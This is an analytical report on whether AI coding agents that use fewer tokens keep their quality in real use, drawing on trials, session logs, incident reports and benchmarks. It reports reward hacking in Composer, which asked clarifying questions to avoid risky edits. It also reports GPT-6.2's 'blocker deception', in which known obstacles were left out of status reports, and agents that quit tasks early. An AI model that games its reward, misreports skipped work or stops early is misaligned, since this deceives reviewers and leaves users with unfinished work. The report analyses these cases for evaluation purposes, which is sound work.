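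An earlier change by Cursor produced a much larger saving. Many developers connect their agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to a model. Each connection can add many long tool descriptions to every request. Cursor began sending only the tools' names and letting the agent look up descriptions when it needed them. In an A/B test, this cut total tokens by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool, though Cursor noted that the saving varied widely with the number of connections a user had installed.

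The 46.9% saving therefore applies to one group of runs and counts tokens, most of which are usually cheap cached input. If those runs accounted for a tenth of all tokens, the saving would reduce Cursor's total by less than 5%. Runs with MCP tools installed but not used would add to that reduction. A benchmark whose agent has no outside tools would show no saving, so it would understate what some users gain.

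Yee also warns that test tasks are often harder than what users typically ask for. Task length alone can change which improvements matter. If the earlier 40-turn run had taken only three turns, its 20,000 tokens of starting text, resent with each call, would have made up 89% of all tokens instead of 34%. Halving the model's output would then save about 2% of the tokens and 13% of the cost, compared with 9% and 22% over 40 turns. Cutting 5,000 tokens from the starting text would save 22% of the tokens over three turns, compared with 8% over 40. A team that mostly makes quick requests could therefore gain more from a harness with less starting text than from a model that writes less.

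When Cursor chose which tools to load on demand, it tracked tokens, cost, speed, failed tool calls and how much people used the agent. These measures would reveal an agent that often called the wrong tool or annoyed people enough that they stopped using it, but they are much less likely to reveal slightly worse code that still runs.

### Trials that changed the model

No company appears to have published a randomised trial on live users that reports both token use and quality for successive versions of a coding agent's model. Of the two closest trials, one does not report token use and the other tests something simpler than an agent.

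*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its own agent model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The new version may have been faster because it wrote less, but Cursor gives no token figures to confirm this.

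Live measures of quality can also mislead. During this training, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed because it monitored how often the model edited code, and it changed the reward. Without that change, the model would have made far fewer edits. It would probably also have used fewer tokens, and more of its edits would have survived because it avoided the risky ones. A trial that tracked only tokens and surviving edits could then have shown lower token use and higher quality, even though the agent was doing less of the work.

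The other trial, from Microsoft, concerns inline suggestions, the edits proposed while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes replacing two of three specialised models with one. Among randomly assigned users, output tokens per response fell by 59%. Much of this probably came from a more compact format. The old model for nearby edits rewrote a block of lines, including unchanged ones, while the new model writes only the changes and enough text to locate them.

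The token count leaves out the third model, which completes code at the cursor and didn't change. Completion accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities for an edit, so the whole system probably saved much less than 59%.

The trial found no statistically significant loss of quality, but its margins were wide:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per response | −59% | −60% to −57% |
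| Suggestions accepted per user | −3% | −12% to +7% |
| Suggestions dismissed per user | +16% | −3% to +35% |
| Accepted characters still there after five minutes | +1% | −8% to +11% |

The token saving is beyond doubt, yet the same data allow for users accepting 12% fewer suggestions or dismissing a third more.

Microsoft then trained the model to handle completion as well, partly by rewarding longer and more complete suggestions. Output per response rose by about 20% compared with the previous combined model, which did not have to handle completion. In a trial that changed only the model, users kept 12% fewer of the suggested characters after five minutes, and dismissals rose by 12%. In a separate trial that also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, users kept 2% fewer characters, which was not a statistically significant drop, and dismissals fell by 10%. So the same model can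 make a product worse or leave it acceptable, depending on the surrounding software.

Microsoft's records also provide a rare check on whether benchmarks predict what users do. The company compared the results of full live trials of 20 candidate models with the models' scores on five offline benchmarks. None of the links it tested was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons. Most comparisons included only eight to ten trials, however, so they could have missed a moderate link. In one early round, two candidates met the targets in both the benchmarks and the live trial, but staff who tried them found misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions.

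### Requests that arrive one message at a time

Session records show where ordinary work differs from benchmark runs, and therefore which token savings are likely to shrink or grow in practice. They can't establish what a new model caused, because users aren't randomly assigned to models.

Benchmarks usually give the whole task at the start. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 agent sessions from users of JetBrains' programming tools. About half contained a single user message, much like a benchmark, and a third contained at least three. Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the other messages, users asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run something. They often switched between kinds of request within a session.

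To measure the effect on cost, the researchers split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into up to three successive messages without adding or removing requirements. Four models attempted both versions in the same harness. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the share of tasks solved. Each condition ran only three times, so small differences in success could have gone unnoticed, but the doubling in cost is unlikely to be noise.

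The experiment didn't compare successive versions of a model, so the effect of splitting on a percentage saving is unknown. The messages also followed a fixed script, while real users react to what they see. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found that users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all exchanges. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. Developers had also paid for the tokens in the other 41%, and a benchmark that stops after one attempt doesn't count the tokens used for corrections.

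### Human pauses and lost caches

The cache may also expire while a person reads the agent's answer before replying. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The average model call read about 154,000 tokens, compared with 59,000 in the worked example, and wrote about 520.

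| Part of the bill | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Cached input | 59.5% |
| Input not served from the cache | 29.2% |
| Output | 11.2% |

A model that wrote 30% less would directly save only about 3.4% of this bill, plus whatever it saved by leaving later calls less to reread. Each category's share of the bill depends on prices. Cached input cost a tenth as much as uncached input at the time, but on some current models it costs a twentieth. At that rate, cached and uncached input would each make up about 42% of the bill, and output 16%.

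After a tool finished, 97.5% of the next call's input was in the cache, compared with 84.4% after a message from the user. Half of the waits for a user lasted no more than 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted over 20 minutes. *TokTier* (2026) analyzed the same data separately and found that the average cached share fell from 96% after a gap of under a minute to 70% after five to fifteen minutes, and to 17% after more than an hour.

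Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of these pauses by recalculating the bill as if the cache had never expired while a user was away, which lowered the total by 12.8%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every token already in the conversation could have come from the cache. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports a limit of 15.8% for a larger set of 8,058 sessions. The limit was 20.3% for Claude and 6.4% for Codex, partly because the Claude sessions had longer conversations.

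Benchmark runs slightly overstate the percentage that shorter output saves, because they have no long pauses between turns. Suppose the developer in the 40-turn example returns an hour later with one more question. The next call rereads about 100,000 tokens at the full rate, which costs 20 cents, almost a third as much as the entire run. After the terse run, it rereads only 90,000 tokens, which costs 18 cents. Including this call, the terse model's saving falls from 22% to 19%, and each further long pause would reduce it a little more.

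Pauses also make it expensive for an agent to ask the user questions. In the larger data set, a lost cache added up to 43 cents on average to each affected message to Claude, and 10 cents for Codex. An agent that asks for a detail may use fewer tokens than one that searches for it, but if the user is at lunch and the cache expires before they reply, rereading the conversation could cost more than the search.

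A few long sessions account for much of the total cost. The median session cost $0.61 and the average $9.70, while the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. A new version of an agent that used half as many tokens in a typical session but slightly more in the longest ones could leave the bill almost unchanged. The developers in TraceLab were mainly researchers recording their own work, so an ordinary software company may have a different mix of short and long sessions. Any team with a few very long sessions would still face the same problem.

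### Who is asking, and for what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much broader group, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude classified the sessions from their transcripts, so the categories depend on a model's judgement. About 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or of directing other agents. The rest went to running software, planning, exploring, analysing data and writing documents.

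The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in those seven months, while the share spent running software rose from 14% to 21%. Many coding benchmarks consist largely of such fixes, so a token saving measured on them would have applied directly to a shrinking share of sessions.

Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took more actions per message when users delegated more, from about eight when users kept most of the execution decisions to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A benchmark agent usually makes every decision after the first message, so its runs probably most resemble the heavily delegated sessions. A model that saves tokens by planning better could save fewer when a person does the planning.

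Token use also depended on how well users understood the task:

| | Novice sessions | Expert sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per message | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per message | 600 | 3,200 |

Part of this gap exists because experts bring different work. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the model and other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output from novice to expert.

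Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Many of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving evidence, since even novices got at least part of what they wanted 77% of the time. The study can't show whether anyone later used the code, and it left out sessions that ran without a user, which may be most like benchmark runs.

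These differences make a team's own logs hard to interpret. Suppose experts and novices each send half of a team's messages, and then new staff raise the novices' share to three-quarters. At the rates in the table, average output per message would fall by a third even though the model had not changed. If the team had upgraded its model in the same month, it could easily attribute both the saving and the drop in successful sessions to the new version.

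## Failures in service linked to reduced token use

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes Anthropic had made to save tokens, waiting time or both. The models stayed the same, and customers who called them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The case shows what can happen when a company makes an existing model reason less, keep less of its reasoning or write less, but it doesn't test a new model that works more efficiently.

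| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Lower effort by default

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with high effort as the default in Claude Code. The model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and those sessions used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also made users' subscription limits last longer.

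Anthropic therefore knew about the loss of quality before it changed the default, but misjudged how much users would mind. A slight average loss can also mean a large loss on hard tasks. In the DeepSWE runs described earlier, other models solved far fewer long tasks at the lowest effort setting than at the highest.

Claude Code showed users a dialog about the new default, medium effort, and later displayed the current setting more prominently. Most users stayed on medium, presumably including many who would have been better off with high. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default and made the even higher xhigh the default for Opus 4.7.

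### A fault that kept deleting the model's reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so later calls include the reasons for earlier edits. After an idle hour the cache has expired, which makes the next message expensive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation. The next message alone would use up a significant part of that user's limit.

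Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, because the cache was already lost and a shorter prompt would be cheaper to reread. After that, the code was supposed to keep all new reasoning. Instead, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted.

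The agent could still see what it had done, but less and less of its reasoning. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. In the earlier experiment with Kimi K3, deleting all of the model's reasoning clearly lowered its success rate. Claude Code's fault was less severe because it kept the latest block of reasoning, but it probably did harm in the same way.

The fault also made sessions more expensive, because each deletion shortened the prompt but caused a cache miss. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, though it hasn't published how much sooner users reached them.

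### An instruction to write less

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, which helps on hard problems but uses more output tokens. To make it briefer, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The same drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance than a single bad result among many evaluations.

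A 3% drop can easily cost more than shorter messages save. In the first section's example, with $2 runs, $20 reviews and half the changes accepted, a 3% relative drop would lower the acceptance rate to 48.5%. Each run would have to be a third cheaper to break even. If Anthropic meant three percentage points, each run would have to be two-thirds cheaper.

The instruction didn't limit the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, but doesn't explain why. Perhaps writing a sentence about what a file contains helps the model notice when its plan doesn't fit. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ made a similar argument and wrote a script to counter the effect. The user said the script improved results, but it targeted five suspected problems at once, so the reported improvement doesn't confirm this explanation.

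### Why testing didn't catch the problems

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish this from the usual variation in complaints.

The reasoning fault was especially hard to find. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a typical benchmark run contains no such pause. Many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hindered the search, one of which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave its automated reviewer the same code and the related repositories, the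 reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

The first evaluations were too narrow to catch the loss caused by the writing instruction. Even the right evaluation can need thousands of runs to detect a loss this small, and Anthropic doesn't say how large its tests were.

Anthropic has since promised several changes:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same build as the public.
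- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and Anthropic will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

A gradual release can catch faults that earlier tests missed, as GitHub's live trial did, but only if the company measures something the fault affects. Running several gradual releases at once can also recreate the confusion of March and April, with different users seeing different problems.

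User complaints are a less reliable way to catch drops in quality when the work is automated. Another Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people in a live session notice a drop and correct the agent, while in an automated pipeline the drop can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### One team's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence comes from an analysis that InfoQ credits to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub. Ben Vanik, whose work was analyzed, posted a version as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from 6,852 Claude Code session files, dated January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls. The work was demanding systems programming, including GPU drivers.

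| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis describes edits that broke the surrounding code, duplicated something that already existed, or inserted new code between a function and the comment explaining it. It argues that Claude took shortcuts because it was reasoning less.

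In early March, Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning, and by March 12 the logs no longer contained any. Each block of reasoning still came with a coded field called a signature. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, signature length correlated with reasoning length at 0.971, so the analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The median block fell from about 2,200 characters up to February 8 to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after March 12.

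The drop in February is more reliable than the later estimates because the logs still contained the full text then. The later estimates assume that the relationship between signatures and reasoning stayed the same after Anthropic changed how it handled the reasoning, and outsiders can't check that assumption. The median block could also have become shorter without a drop in total reasoning, if the model started to reason more often but in smaller amounts.

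### Cherny's reply

Cherny replied to the analysis on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the model's reasoning from users did not change the reasoning itself, and that it made responses faster because Claude Code no longer had to summarize the reasoning.

He named two other changes that could have mattered. One was the switch to medium effort, which he still defended as the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. The other was adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, which let the model decide how long to reason instead of working within a fixed budget.

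The dates fit the February change better. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and the estimated length of reasoning barely moved when the default changed. But a new model also came out on February 9, so if Vanik's team switched to it on release, the logs reflect a change of model as well as a change in reasoning. InfoQ found that the symptoms in the logs closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but most of the decline came before any of those changes, and the logs end two weeks before the instruction to write less.

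In a later post, Cherny gave more direct evidence about adaptive thinking, from five transcripts of another dissatisfied user's sessions, all run at high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number or a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

That is the closest link in the case between missing reasoning and particular mistakes. But a user chose those five transcripts because something had gone wrong, and Claude may have got many other turns right without reasoning. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user who tried this reported a huge improvement, but another kept getting poor results. Anthropic's report on the three changes doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

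### Whether less reasoning raised the team's costs

The analysis also argues that Anthropic's savings reversed. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and gets a change right, it costs less than one that reasons for 200 tokens and needs ten attempts. As evidence, the analysis compares the team's use in February and March:

| | February | March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 5,608 | 5,701 | 2% |
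| Calls to the model | 1,498 | 119,341 | 80-fold |
| Output tokens | 0.97 million | 62.6 million | 64-fold |
| Estimated cost at pay-per-token prices | $345 | $42,121 | 122-fold |

Much of this increase was deliberate. In February the team ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of its software. In March it ran five to ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects, and some agents started other agents. The benvanik analysis attributes a 5- to 10-fold increase to this expansion and a further 10- to 15-fold increase to retries and corrections. But it didn't measure the second effect and seems to have attributed to it whatever increase the expansion didn't explain. The busiest day was March 7, the day before the start of the period the analysis labels as degraded.

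The February figures also can't be complete. Each user message normally requires at least one call to the model, yet the table lists 5,608 messages and only 1,498 calls. The analysis describes its January records, which show just 97 calls, as incomplete, but it treats February as a reliable baseline. Its other figures imply roughly 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, more than ten for every model call it counted in both months. The true increase in cost was therefore probably much smaller than 122-fold, and these figures don't show whether less reasoning raised or lowered the cost of a finished change.

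One of the measures of quality has a similar weakness. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The script was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik had added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script was bound to find more of them in the period it was written for.

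The counts of files read and edited don't have this problem, and they show that the agent's behaviour changed a lot. But they come from one team, whose workload changed in the same weeks as the model, its way of reasoning and its default effort. Managing many sessions at once could by itself lead to more interruptions, and new projects might need fewer files read per edit than careful changes to an old one.

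In the discussion below Cherny's first post, a developer who hadn't noticed the new lower-effort default estimated that fixing the resulting problems had taken about a day of work. For most teams, a day of a developer's time would cost far more than the tokens saved.

### Early reports on GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In independent runs, the models were efficient but not clearly better at coding. Some early testers found them frustrating to work with. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints about unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too soon and hard-to-follow summaries. One tester spent days trying to improve a coding project and ended up with worse performance than before. Others praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

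In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions and judged them mostly negative. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new models very token-efficient and said OpenAI still had work to do on making them nice to use.

These complaints don't show that saving tokens caused the failures. A loop uses more tokens and an abandoned task uses fewer, so a general push towards brevity wouldn't easily explain both. People who post about a new model on its first day are also not a random sample of its users, and some of them may have tested an earlier version. According to Keverenge, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had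 missed. Keverenge doesn't say whether those changes dealt with loops or unfinished work.

OpenAI found a related problem in its own tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that keeps an agent from completing part of its task. According to the card's overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

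Suppose an agent can't reach the test database, skips the tests that need it and reports the change as finished. The run uses fewer tokens, but the reviewer has to find out that the tests were skipped. If reviewers respond by checking everything more carefully, and this adds 10% to the cost of a $20 review, the extra $2 equals the full cost of the run in the earlier example, so even a free run would only offset it.

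The system card compares two versions of a model, so it is stronger evidence of a change than the testers' complaints. But it doesn't link the change to token use, since OpenAI may have altered many things between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. A model needs very few tokens to say that it skipped a test, so it would save almost nothing by leaving that out.

### Fable 5.2 and turns that end too soon

*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, published by the model's developer, Anthropic, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes hands control back to the user before the work is done. It may end with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Anthropic says this happens more often at low and medium effort, but doesn't say how often.

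The same guide reports that Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels in Anthropic's testing, which gives customers a reason to choose low effort. A team that switched because of those scores could save a lot of tokens, but it would be using one of the settings at which the model is most likely to stop early. Anthropic recommends low effort for quick, well-specified tasks and high effort for hard coding and long unattended runs, so the savings may carry over to the quick tasks but not to the harder or longer work.

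According to the guide, the effort setting barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, so a lower setting must save tokens mainly through less reasoning and fewer tool calls. Some of the skipped calls are unnecessary, but when the agent stops early, others are needed to finish the task. The token count is then lower because the model stopped, which doesn't explain why it stopped. Anthropic doesn't attribute early stopping to training for efficiency, and its guide offers no evidence either way.

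Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to the system prompt that tells the model to keep going while the user's work is unfinished. Vanik's script did much the same by forcing the agent to continue. Either method loses some of the token saving, because the agent then does the work it would have skipped. Forcing an agent to continue can also cause problems when it has a good reason to stop, such as a decision that only the user can make.

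If an agent stops early while the developer is at the keyboard, the developer may lose little more than the time it takes to type "continue", but the stop matters more when nobody is watching. An agent that stops at a timeout late in the evening uses very few tokens overnight, and the developer finds the task unfinished in the morning.

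## Whether the savings survive code review

A change that passes every test can still fail review, for instance because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the team's conventions, alters unrelated files, or makes later work harder. To avoid some of these faults, an agent has to read nearby code, which uses tokens. A model that reads less can therefore keep its test score while reviewers accept fewer of its changes.

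### What tests don't check

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project, where the task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere the program prints one. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would still see the right text, so a test that compares the program's output can't detect the problem. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Under the project's criteria, this is a reason to reject the model's change.

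Tests can also be stricter than reviewers, like the test that required the name `get_annotation`, which the task didn't mention. OpenAI says this can happen because developers write the tests to check one particular solution. So the share of changes that pass a benchmark's tests could be higher or lower than the share a maintainer would accept.

### What maintainers did with passing changes

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

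Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejections concerned style or the project's standards, while others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

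The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, so the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual in that respect. The tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

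METR didn't compare token use, but in the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark. In METR's study, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
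|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

A buyer who looked only at tokens and test scores would have seen that GPT-5 used far fewer tokens and scored nearly as well. These estimates are rough, and the two studies used different harnesses. The models also come from different companies, so GPT-5's weaker code may be unrelated to its low token use.

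### FrontierCode

METR's method needs a maintainer for every change, which makes it too slow for comparing many models. Cognition's FrontierCode has maintainers write down their standards in advance. For the first version, released in June 2026, more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects created 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Graders then apply the standards automatically:

| Question | How the benchmark checks it |
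|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt if the agent chose different names |
| Are the agent's own tests useful? | They must fail on the original, broken code |
| Did the agent change too much? | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
| Does the project still build and meet its style rules? | The project's own commands |
| Is the code well designed? | A model compares it with a written standard |

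Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. A model's average score is therefore somewhat lower than the share of its changes that a maintainer would accept.

On the 50 hardest tasks in that first version, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, but GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens. Lu and colleagues describe this as a better trade-off between cost and intelligence. That is true if running the model is the only cost, but a team that reviewed every attempt would read roughly twice as many from GPT-5.5 for each one it could merge.

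Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came much closer to its more expensive rivals. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that it scored 50.0% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, at about a quarter of the cost. The main set is the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Seven weeks later, Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one piece of code and a similar piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The table shows some of the scores, with each model at its best effort setting.

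| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

SWE-2 went from 94% of Astra's score to 56%. Cognition makes both the model and the benchmark, so it had no obvious reason to design a test on which SWE-2 would do badly. SWE-2 also fell behind on Terminal-Bench, where it beat Astra on version 2.1 (92.8% to 89.9%) but scored less than half as high as Astra on version 4. SWE-2 roughly matched Astra's quality at low cost only on the older tasks.

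These are different models, so the comparison can't show that using fewer tokens caused the drop. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which fell by an even larger proportion, so the weakness may come from the original model. For a buyer, though, the cause matters less than the fact that the models nearly tied on one set of tasks but not on a harder one.

GPT-6.2 Sol is the best counterexample. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about one-fifth of the cost. Most of that difference comes from price, since OpenAI charges exactly a quarter as much for Sol as for Astra for fresh input, cached input and output. The rest suggests that Sol's tokens would have cost roughly 20% less than Astra's even at equal prices.

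So the model that used fewer tokens wrote code that was about as good, by a standard that includes design, scope and thoroughness. But a half-point gap is well within what chance could produce. Even in Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, with about 400 attempts per model, chance can easily shift the gap between two models by several points. OpenAI also chose which result to announce.

### When agents extend their own code

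A maintainer can approve a change that looks fine but makes the next one harder. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents have to build on their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rework it or build around it.

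Each step starts with a new conversation, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the code. The agent never sees the tests. A step counts as fully solved only if the code passes every test for that step and all earlier ones.

The benchmark also measures two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

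weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose one function has 20 paths and 100 lines, for a weight of 200, and ten others have 4 paths and 25 lines, for a weight of 20 each. Erosion is then 50%. If the agent keeps adding special cases to the large function instead of writing new functions, erosion rises.

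None of the 15 models solved every step of any problem. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. On average, 44% of agents' code counted as verbose, compared with 19% in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the human-maintained projects.

The results include successive versions from the same company, which makes them useful for judging whether a cheaper version writes worse code:

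| Model | Cost per step | Steps fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.17 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $2.17 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | $0.85 | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | $0.66 | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.72 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |

GPT-5.3 Codex cost 22% less than its predecessor and did better on all three other measures. Opus 4.7 cost 32% less than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token, with similar success and slightly more verbose code, but most OpenRouter customers who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 paid more. A difference of one or two percentage points in steps solved is only a few steps out of 196, so neither pair shows a reliable change in success. There is also no sign that either newer model wrote much worse code.

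GPT-5.5 cost 2.1 times as much per step as GPT-5.4. OpenAI had doubled its prices, so GPT-5.5 probably used about as many tokens as GPT-5.4, if the mix of input and output was similar. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens on three coding benchmarks, but it doesn't seem to have done so on this benchmark. The extra money may still have bought better work, since GPT-5.5 solved more steps than any other model and wrote the least verbose code. Orlanski and colleagues report each model's best run, so other runs might give somewhat different figures.

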